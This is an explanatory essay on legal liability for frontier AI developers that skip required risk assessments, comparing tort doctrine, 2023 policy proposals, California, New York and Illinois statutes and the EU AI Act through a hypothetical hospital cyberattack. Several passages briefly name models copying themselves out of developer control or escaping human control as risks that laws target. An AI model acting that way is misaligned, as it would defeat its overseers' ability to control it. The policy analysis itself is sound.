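# Liability for AI developers who skip required risk assessments

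## What does it mean to make a developer liable for a missed assessment?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before releasing a new model, they usually test whether it could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. This testing was voluntary at first, but laws in the European Union and California now require parts of it, which raises the question of what should happen to a company that fails to do the required testing.

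Making a developer liable for a missed assessment means attaching a civil consequence to that failure. A required assessment is a risk assessment or model evaluation that the developer must by law carry out before or during deployment. It counts as missed if the developer never did it, did it inadequately, or did it and then disregarded it. Civil law has two main ways to impose liability. The state can sue the developer for a sum of money, or a person harmed by the model can sue for compensation. Some laws allow the state to act before anybody is hurt.

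### What a required assessment contains

Developers cannot determine a model's abilities from its design. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly during training and may go unnoticed. It recommends that assessments examine which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how controllable it is, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. It also recommends comparing the model with what people can already do without it. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger.

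The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, divides a full assessment into four steps. The developer identifies the large-scale risks the model could create, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. A developer that signs the Code commits to completing this process at least once before putting the model on the market.

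The analysis includes dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In a cyber evaluation, testers might ask the model to find a flaw in software and write a program that exploits it, inside an isolated network. A failed attempt proves little by itself, because the same model may succeed with more computing time, better tools or a differently worded request. Testers must therefore match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, under the Code's appendix on evaluations, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They should also have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must attack the safeguards to learn whether they hold.

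The developer then has to use the result to decide whether and how to release the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch a scale of responses, from least to most restrictive: release without special restrictions, closer monitoring where the findings are inconclusive, release with safeguards such as identity checks on users, and no release.

### Four ways to miss an assessment

- The developer never does it. A company may have tested its model thoroughly for help with biological weapons and still have missed the cyber assessment. The Code lists cyber offence among the risks that every signatory must examine.
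- The developer cuts it short. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. In practice some outside evaluators have had longer than that, some less than a week, and some no access before release. Too little computing power or staff can do the same damage as too little time, since a software bug that nobody has time to find can make a model look weaker than it is.
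- The developer gives the work to unqualified people. The Code's indicative qualifications include a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, or three years of work in the field. Anderljung and colleagues call the eliciting of capabilities from a new model something of an "art", and warn that a shallow audit can create false assurance.
- The developer does the assessment and ignores the result. Its testers report that the model can break into networks, and the company releases it without the safeguards that this finding calls for.

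Whether an evaluation took place is usually a plain fact, but experts can disagree about whether it was long enough or its staff good enough, since these are matters of degree. Not every omitted test counts as a missed assessment, because the Code allows a developer to rely on earlier work that still fits the model and waives outside evaluation for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

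### The hospital case

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the legal possibilities. Suppose that a law requires a cyber evaluation before release, and that a developer releases a model in March without one to keep up with a competitor. In September, a user who knows little about hacking uses the model to write malware and shuts down a hospital network for six days. The attack ruins some of the hospital's servers. The hospital cancels operations and loses revenue. It also turns ambulances away, and one patient reaches treatment hours late and suffers permanent brain damage. The police arrest the attacker and find his exchanges with the model on his laptop. He has no money, so the victims seek compensation from the developer.

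van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a close relative of this case, in which a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. They think it plausible that existing American law already makes the developer liable, while conceding that there is little if any case law on general-purpose models. The laptop in the hospital case is also a piece of luck. As they point out, someone whose bank login a thief has stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved.

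### What a victim ordinarily has to prove

The victims would sue in tort. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to people or property. A tort is a civil wrong, so a court finds the defendant liable rather than guilty. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures have made most of it.

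The most common claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is the easiest element for the patient to prove. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, even without a contract, so it does not matter that she has never used the model or heard of its maker.

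To prove breach, a plaintiff must show that the developer did less than a careful developer would have done. The missing assessment is her best evidence, but she must still persuade the court that reasonable care required one, unless a rule of law already settles that question.

To establish causation, the patient must show two things. The first is that her injury would not have happened but for the breach. This is hard to show when the breach is a skipped test, because nobody knows what the test would have found, whether the developer would have acted on it, or whether the resulting safeguards would have stopped this attacker. The second is that the link between breach and injury is direct enough, which usually means that the developer could reasonably have anticipated such an injury. The attacker's crime came between the breach and the injury, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe a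 modern tendency of courts to treat such an act as breaking the causal chain only if it was unforeseeable. AI companies have themselves warned of serious misuse, so it would be hard for a developer to argue that it could not have foreseen it. Some courts, however, have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

The last element is damage of a kind the law recognises. Brain damage and ruined servers both qualify. If the attack had cost the hospital only revenue, its claim would be weaker, because courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss.

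Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the plaintiff does not have to argue about reasonable care. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they are slow to add new ones. Products liability, a related body of law, makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. The Congressional Research Service presents it as a form of strict liability, while van der Merwe and colleagues describe a mixture, with some rules that closely resemble negligence. Products liability may not cover AI models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, since no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

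How much a missed assessment helps a plaintiff depends on which of these standards applies. The missed assessment is central to a negligence suit, but under a general rule of strict liability the developer would owe the same compensation whether or not it had tested the model.

A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for what she lost and can include money for pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages as punishment.

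### Three kinds of consequence

All of this is the position before a legislature does anything special about missed assessments. It can attach consequences to them in three ways.

Liability can punish the omission even if nobody has been hurt, usually through a civil penalty that the developer pays to the state for breaking a rule. In the hospital case, a public authority such as a state's attorney general could sue in April, five months before the attack. It would have to prove that the law required a cyber evaluation and that the developer did not carry one out. Questions about the attacker, the patient and causation would not come up. California's SB 53 provides for penalties of this general type, of up to $1 million per violation. According to the text in AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws, only the Attorney General can sue for them.

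Penalizing a missed assessment can prevent harm, because a developer that faces a penalty in April may run the evaluation and add safeguards before the attack in September. But the authority may struggle to find out about the missed assessment in time, since a company has little reason to announce that it skipped a test and there is no victim to complain until the attack. The state also keeps the penalty, so the patient and the hospital must bring their own suits for compensation.

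A second possibility is to make those suits easier to win. Here the patient and the hospital sue after September for their own losses. If a defendant has broken a statute meant to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Lawyers call the conclusive version negligence per se. The patient would then no longer need to prove from scratch that a careful developer evaluates its models. Ramakrishnan observes that having to prove breach adds to a plaintiff's costs and uncertainty, which lowers the settlement she can expect and may deter her from suing at all.

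A plaintiff who proves breach must still prove that it caused the harm. A legislature could fill this gap with a rebuttable presumption. The court would then assume, for instance, that a proper evaluation would have revealed the model's hacking ability and led to safeguards that stopped the attack, unless the developer proved otherwise. The presumption would improve the plaintiff's chance of recovering damages without changing the amount. This is arguably fair, since the evidence is missing because of the developer's own omission. The objection is that some developers would pay for attacks that no evaluation would have prevented.

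A statute can also grant a private right of action, which lets individuals sue for a breach of the statute itself. Without one, the patient can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, as long as the statute does not remove existing remedies.

The third approach imposes a stricter standard of liability or increases the sum owed, without changing who can sue or when. A legislature could keep negligence for developers that complete the required assessment and impose strict liability on those that do not. Ramakrishnan cites a similar proposal from 2016, in which Matthew Scherer argued that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a dedicated agency has not certified as safe.

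In the hospital case, such a rule would remove the dispute about care and also change what the patient must prove about causation. Under strict liability she would need to connect her injury to the model, rather than to the missing evaluation as in negligence, and the exchanges on the laptop largely establish that connection. The developer could no longer escape liability by showing that an evaluation would have found nothing, though it might still argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its model, was the legal cause.

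Raising the sum means allowing punitive damages, or making them easier to obtain, when a developer has missed an assessment. Courts reserve punitive damages for egregious conduct, so they fit a company that read its testers' warning and released the model anyway much better than one that finished a 20-day evaluation in 17 days. According to a summary on Justia, a legal information site, the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages must be reasonable and proportionate to the plaintiff's harm. The patient's award would therefore have to be proportionate to her own injury, even if the same release had put many other hospitals at risk.

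## What did the proposals of 2023 ask for?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, when neither the United States nor the European Union required companies to test such models before release. Over the following months, researchers, campaigners and legislators published competing plans for regulating them. All of the plans included some form of testing, and most would also have held developers responsible for harm their models caused. They contained much less detail on how testing should affect liability, particularly whether a company that skipped the tests should be easier to sue than one that did them. The clearest answer was in a European proposal made before ChatGPT's release, which never became law.

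### Audits, fines and licences

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Its paper *Policymaking in the Pause*, published in April, recommended how governments should use that time. The paper called for independent auditors to examine any model that was general-purpose, trained with a large amount of computing power, or intended for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Among other things, the auditors would check whether someone could use the model as a weapon. Developers would need a certificate to release such a model, and to get one they would have to show that they had taken measures against the risks and disclose those that remained.

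The institute also wanted companies to complete an earlier risk assessment, before training. Governments would give a company access to large amounts of specialised computing power only after it had done so. A company that skipped the assessment would lack the computing power to train its model, so governments could enforce the requirement without a lawsuit. However, they would have to monitor data centres and the supply of chips extensively.

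The institute recommended that developers of general-purpose systems be strictly liable for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. If a developer had authorised another company to deploy its system, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. The institute said that a liability law should "impose a financial cost for failing to exercise necessary diligence". Strict liability does this only indirectly, because the developer in the hospital case would owe the same sum even if its model had passed every audit. The institute still favours this approach, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) has since put into a model bill.

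In July Anderljung and colleagues proposed several ways to enforce safety standards, none of which involved lawsuits by victims. Companies could volunteer for certification, though they expected this to be insufficient on its own. A supervisory authority could publish the names of companies that broke the rules, fine them, and in egregious cases bar them from the market. Their example of an egregious case is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage and ignores a regulator's explicit instructions.

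Fines of this kind come after the breach, so the authors also considered licences, which would let a government stop a release in advance. They compared this with medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing. A licence for release might still come too late, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally first, so the authors also discussed licences for development. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk models, and they warned that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

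According to an appendix, the proposed regulation was meant to cover only models that could cause harm so serious that remedies after the fact, such as damages, would be insufficient. This is probably why victims are absent. It is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone, but a weaker reason to leave lawsuits out, since a model capable of a catastrophe can also cause smaller harms, such as six days of disruption at one hospital, for which damages work reasonably well.

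Two months later, in September, Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked for both in a one-page framework for a US AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

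In a separate paragraph, the senators asked Congress to make companies liable when their systems "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court can recognise. Both the oversight body and private individuals could bring cases. A company would be liable for the harm whether or not it had skipped a test. The senators did not say whether a plaintiff would have to prove negligence, or whether it would be easier to win against a company that had released its model without a licence. In the hospital case, the oversight body could have acted in March and the patient could have sued after September, but nothing in the framework connects the two proceedings. She might still have benefited, because the senators also wanted a public database of models and serious incidents that her lawyers could have searched for evidence.

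### Foreseeable harm and listed harms

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) calls for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, so that they can check whether the systems can, for example, copy themselves without human help, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. If the state runs the test, the developer can skip it only by refusing access or releasing the model first. Companies would also have to show that their plans kept the risks below an acceptable level.

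Bengio and colleagues devoted one sentence to liability, saying that governments should hold developers and owners of frontier models legally accountable for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". This resembles negligence, because it excuses a developer from harm that no reasonable precaution would have avoided. But it leaves unclear how the standard applies to a missed assessment. A developer that never ran the cyber evaluation could argue that it had not foreseen the attack on the hospital. The obvious reply is that a careful developer would have run the evaluation and would then have known, but the proposal did not specify whether foresight means what the company knew or what a proper test would have revealed. A law that adopted the first meaning would reward developers for not testing.

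The 2023 proposals asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control, and to halt it if necessary. Until laws were in place, they asked companies to publish commitments stating which safety measures they would take if a test found a particular dangerous capability.

Mackenzie Arnold, of the research organisation Legal Priorities Project, gave the most detailed treatment of liability on 8 November, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023). The statement begins with criminal misuse. Liability does little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law. AI developers have more control over who gets access to a powerful model, yet they may escape liability because of the criminal's intervening act.

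Arnold therefore asked Congress to make developers, and some of the companies that deploy their models, strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The precedent was strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. Arnold wanted the same standard for harm caused by a model acting without human oversight, for example by copying itself out of the developer's control or altering itself. If such a law counted hospitals as critical infrastructure, the patient would no longer have to show that the developer had been careless.

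Arnold also wanted to require developers to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse and for unexpected ones that emerge as models grow. An agency would update these duties as methods improved. The strict liability did not depend on the duties, but they could matter for harms that were not on the list. Arnold wanted Congress to preserve claims under state law, and a state court might treat the breach of a federal duty to test as evidence of negligence. Of the five proposals from 2023, this one comes closest to connecting a missed test with a victim's suit, but Arnold left courts to make that connection.

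The statement also discusses model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtains them can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Arnold suggested that Congress consider strict liability for harm that criminals cause with weights that they have stolen or that the developer has published. If the rule covered only theft, a company could avoid it by publishing the weights itself. If it covered both, it could discourage open publication, which has been a major source of innovation, and would punish companies that had suffered a theft despite careful security. Arnold therefore suggested letting developers apply for a safe harbour, or limiting the rule to the largest companies. Arnold did not propose making a completed risk assessment one of the conditions of the safe harbour, but a legislature could do so.

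### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a more direct link in September 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have applied to fault-based claims, in which the victim must ordinarily prove damage, fault and a causal link between the two. The Commission recognized that causation could be nearly impossible to prove against the maker of an AI system, because the evidence lies inside the company and inside a model that few people understand. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023), a paper for the Future of Life Institute, describes the Commission's two remedies. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and would presume part of the causal chain.

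Suppose that the hospital is in an EU country and that the law there obliged the developer to run the cyber evaluation. The case would go roughly as follows:

1. The hospital proves that the developer broke its duty of care by releasing the model without the evaluation.
2. The court presumes that this breach led to the model's output, in this case the malware.
3. The hospital proves that the malware shut down its network.
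4. The developer tries to disprove the presumption, for instance by showing that a proper evaluation would not have found the model's hacking ability.

The presumption would therefore help the hospital with causation but not with fault, which it would still have to prove for itself.

Fernandez thought this was too little and asked for different changes for different kinds of AI. For high-risk systems with a narrow purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, a company that had broken the AI Act's safety rules would have to prove that it was not at fault. It could avoid liability by showing either that it had taken the required care or that its system had not caused the damage. For general-purpose systems, she wanted strict liability. She argued that courts had no accepted standard of care to apply to these systems, and that even experts in machine learning would struggle to explain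 why one had produced a particular output.

She supported this by comparing the terms of service of five developers: OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five disclaimed liability for most types of damage, and four capped what they would pay at $200 or less, or at the price the user had paid. These terms would not affect the patient in the hospital case, who never agreed to them. They matter more to small companies that build products on someone else's model. Victims may sue these companies first, and the companies may then be unable to recover the money from the developer.

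Under her amendments, a missed assessment could have decided a case against the maker of recruitment software, but it would have made no difference to a claim against a frontier developer. This was deliberate, because frontier developers would have been strictly liable, and strict liability gives victims more than any presumption can. But it would also have removed the only link between missed assessments and compensation for the models that worried the institute most.

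The directive never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The revised Product Liability Directive, a companion measure on defective products, passed.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What must be assessed | Who enforces | Can victims sue? | Standard | Does liability depend on a missed assessment? |
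|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive (September 2022) | Nothing new; it relied on duties in other laws | National courts | Yes | Fault, with part of causation presumed | Yes, if the omission broke a duty of care |
| Future of Life Institute (April 2023) | Risks of powerful models, before training and before release | Accredited auditors and national AI agencies | Yes | Strict liability | No |
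| Anderljung and colleagues (July 2023) | Dangerous capabilities and controllability | A supervisory or licensing authority | Not discussed | Compliance with safety standards | Penalties do; compensation is not discussed |
| Senator Blumenthal and Senator Hawley (September 2023) | Models that need a licence, before deployment | An oversight body, perhaps with state attorneys general | Yes | Not stated | No |
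| Bengio and colleagues (October 2023) | Dangerous capabilities, with access for regulators | Regulators | Not stated | Harm that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | Not stated |
| Arnold (November 2023) | Capabilities open to misuse and emergent capabilities | Courts, with an agency that updates the duties | Yes | Strict liability for listed harms | No, for the listed harms |
| Fernandez's amendments to the directive (November 2023) | As in the directive | National courts, with help from AI Act authorities | Yes | Strict for general-purpose systems, presumed fault for narrower high-risk ones | Only for the narrower systems |

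Amendments aside, one of these six proposals, the AI Liability Directive, made a victim's claim depend on the developer's failure to do what the law required. Four called for both testing and liability but did not link them. The sixth, by Anderljung and colleagues, proposed penalties for missed assessments but gave victims no role in enforcement.

### Early objections

Some critics objected to the testing rules themselves. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), four academics in law, economics and management, argued that the EU should rely mainly on liability for harmful outcomes. They thought companies would learn to "game the system" if the law prescribed particular steps in advance. They gave no example of a company doing so, but a developer that faces liability only for a missing assessment has a reason to complete the cheapest one that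 counts.

They also doubted that companies could comply with some of the rules. The draft AI Act required the data used to train high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. They pointed out that even a model trained on all the text on the internet learns only from what people have chosen to make public. This is a serious problem for any plan to base liability on breach, because if nobody can satisfy a duty, every developer has broken it, and a court can't use the breach to determine which of them was careless.

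Kretschmer and colleagues would replace most of these rules with liability divided between the developer of a system and the company that deploys it. For example, if a parking garage uses AI to read number plates and the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update. If somebody gets in with a fake plate, the garage should bear the loss. A chatbot changes continuously as it learns from its users, so developer and deployer should share liability for attacks that exploit this. Both should also have to correct unlawful results quickly.

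A duty to correct makes sense when a chatbot libels someone, but it would do nothing for the patient with brain damage. The authors also accepted that society might prohibit some AI systems in advance or regard their risks as unacceptable, as with nuclear technology. Their criticism is therefore more persuasive against detailed rules for everyday software than against a cyber evaluation of a frontier model.

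Anderljung and colleagues, who supported mandatory testing, acknowledged that methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, and that rules made too soon could entrench poor methods in law. They also worried that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies that held licences, and that regulators who depended on those companies for expertise would come to favour them.

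### What the NTIA left open

American officials did not resolve any of this. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, collected comments on how to hold AI companies to account and published its conclusions in March 2024. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the report's section on liability, treats the subject as largely beyond its scope and leaves it to courts, agencies and legislatures. It lists the questions they would have to answer: whether liability should be strict or based on fault, how rules that apply before release should interact with liability after harm, and whether an auditor who does a poor job should be liable only to the company that hired it or also to the public.

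In their comments, the parties disagreed widely about who should be liable. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI. Salesforce, which sells AI tools to other businesses, argued that its customers are the ones who decide how to use the tools and know the risk to the people affected. Others wanted liability to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, though the parties could still disagree about who that was.

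The NTIA explained why records from audits and assessments matter in court under any standard of liability. Better records can help people harmed by AI trace the cause and decide whether to sue, and a company can use them to show that it followed a defensible process. A developer that skips an assessment gives up that defence, but it also leaves victims with less evidence.

Few commenters discussed giving companies a safe harbour in return for good practice, and some of those who did were doubtful. Protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith had more support. The Future Society, a non-profit, warned against "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit mainly to escape liability. It also opposed shifting all liability to auditors, because this would assume that they already knew how to find novel risks.

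## What do statutes now impose for a missed assessment?

Since 2023, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the EU has adopted the AI Act. The state laws require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, but do not specify which tests to run, so a developer breaks them mainly by skipping a test it promised. The AI Act itself requires the assessment. Under all four laws, only a public authority can seek a penalty, and none expressly lets an injured person sue over a missed assessment.

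### SB 1047

California first tried to require assessments directly through *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), which Senator Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. The final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations.

The bill required developers to assess, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to implement safeguards, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models that give a human attacker precise instructions, so the developer in the hospital case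 would probably have violated it in March by releasing its model without a cyber evaluation.

Much of the argument about liability was about when the state could act. Early versions of the bill let the Attorney General seek penalties before anyone was hurt. In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener it would support the bill only with amendments. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to test these models, so the state might enforce the wrong methods. Anthropic preferred to hold a company liable if its model caused a catastrophe and its safety plan had been inadequate.

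Wiener accepted part of this in August. His amendments limited penalties for unsafe models to violations that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance. The amendments also dropped a new agency and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. In the hospital case, the amendments would have made it much harder for the state to collect a penalty in April, when the model was on sale but nobody had yet attacked the hospital.

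The remaining penalties were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that barely met the $100 million threshold, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million.

Supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said the bill mostly required what companies had already promised to do voluntarily. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would discourage developers from publishing model weights, because they could be blamed for what others did with them. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that its coverage depended on models' size and cost, so it would apply to large models doing harmless work but not to small, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. This objection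 concerns the bill's scope, not what the penalty for skipping a test should be.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a milder law exactly a year later. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. According to the text in AGORA, such a developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". This is a safety policy that describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

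- how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what safeguards it applies in response;
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release the model;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it manages risks from using its own models internally.

The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, summarising the assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

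The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or does not follow its own framework. Misleading statements are exempt if the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

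SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a policy, not to carry out a particular test. The difference matters most for a developer that never promised the test. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether new models can help with biological weapons and whether they can carry out cyberattacks on their own, but doesn't promise to run the second test with the safeguards switched off. If it tests the model only with the safeguards on, it has probably not broken SB 53, even if every competent evaluator would have switched them off. A company that had promised this step and left it out would have broken the law, even though it took the same precautions.

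Under SB 53, a company's framework must cover the assessment of dangerous capabilities, and a company that claimed to have done a test it skipped would be making a misleading statement. But the law sets no minimum length for evaluations and no required qualifications for evaluators, so a vague promise is safer for the company than a precise one. The company can also change its framework, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer in a hurry might therefore drop a promised test, release the model the next day and announce the change several weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the framework on its website at the time of release, and the statute doesn't settle the point.

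The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. In the hospital case, a human attacker asked for the malware and used it himself. A model that only helps such attackers seems to fall outside the definition, no matter how many hospitals they could attack, so SB 53 would not require the developer to consider that risk. If the company had promised to test for it anyway, the Attorney General could argue that skipping the test violated the framework, and the company could answer that the statute covers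 only promises about catastrophic risk.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, does not expressly rule out private suits over violations. The question is open in California, though a court may be reluctant to find a right to sue that the legislature did not mention. Employees responsible for managing critical risks do have an express right to sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation or a serious danger, and a court can award them legal fees. This right may matter for missed assessments because these employees are often the only people who know that a test was skipped.

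### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. According to the summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would have banned deploying any frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban would have applied even to a developer that had never promised to test its model, if the state could show that the model was too dangerous to release.

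Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article and drops the original's ban on unreasonably risky models. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

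RAISE now follows SB 53 closely, with the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten subjects for the safety policy. RAISE requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these subjects, whereas SB 53 only requires it to describe how it approaches them. This difference may make an evasive policy a little easier to challenge in New York. RAISE also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

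Before they may operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file. The requirement resembles a licence, but a company can file without passing or even completing a safety test. The office can write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could make missed assessments more visible.

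Illinois came next with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The act copies most of the other two laws and adds an annual audit, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls unique to the state. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

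A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the law's requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send one to the Attorney General. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces the same maximum penalties as in New York.

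Under the other two laws, a state official may never learn that a company skipped a promised test. The audit addresses this weakness, since an auditor who compares the framework with the company's internal records has a good chance of noticing. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the statute, including whether it followed its own policy, not whether the policy called for the right tests. A company that never promised a cyber evaluation could pass its audit without doing one. California legislators have considered related schemes, in which private bodies would certify developers (SB 813) or auditors would register with the state (AB 1405).

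New York and Illinois both say that their laws create no private right of action. But all three states preserve rights and remedies under other laws, so the patient in the hospital case could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act creates a duty that does not depend on a company's promises. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

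A developer can follow the European Commission's Code of Practice to show compliance. One that refuses to sign must show in some other adequate way that it meets the duties, so it can't escape the cyber evaluation by leaving it out of its policy. The details are open to argument, because Article 55 gives no number of days or testers, and the Code's 20-day period doesn't bind a company that has chosen another method. A developer that did a short cyber evaluation of a powerful model might therefore have a reasonable defence, while one that did none would have a weak defence.

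Only the Commission can enforce these duties. It can request documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. For intentional or negligent violations, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing to give it access to the model. The Commission can act before anyone is injured, so it could act against the hospital developer in April.

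The AI Act does not itself give victims a claim for damages. They would have to rely on national law, including the rules that implement the revised Product Liability Directive.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer assess the model? | As its own policy provides | As its own policy provides | As its own policy provides, with an annual audit of compliance | Yes, by state-of-the-art methods |
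| What must it publish? | Its policy and summaries of assessments | The same | The same, and a redacted audit report | Mainly a summary of training data; records of evaluations go to the Commission on request |
| Who can seek the main penalties? | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
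| Private right of action for a missed assessment? | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded | None granted |
| Is skipping a test that the developer never promised a breach? | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if adequate evaluation required it |

### The caps beside revenue

A company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as large under the state laws. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and a $3 million penalty is about 0.6%. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be roughly $15 million.

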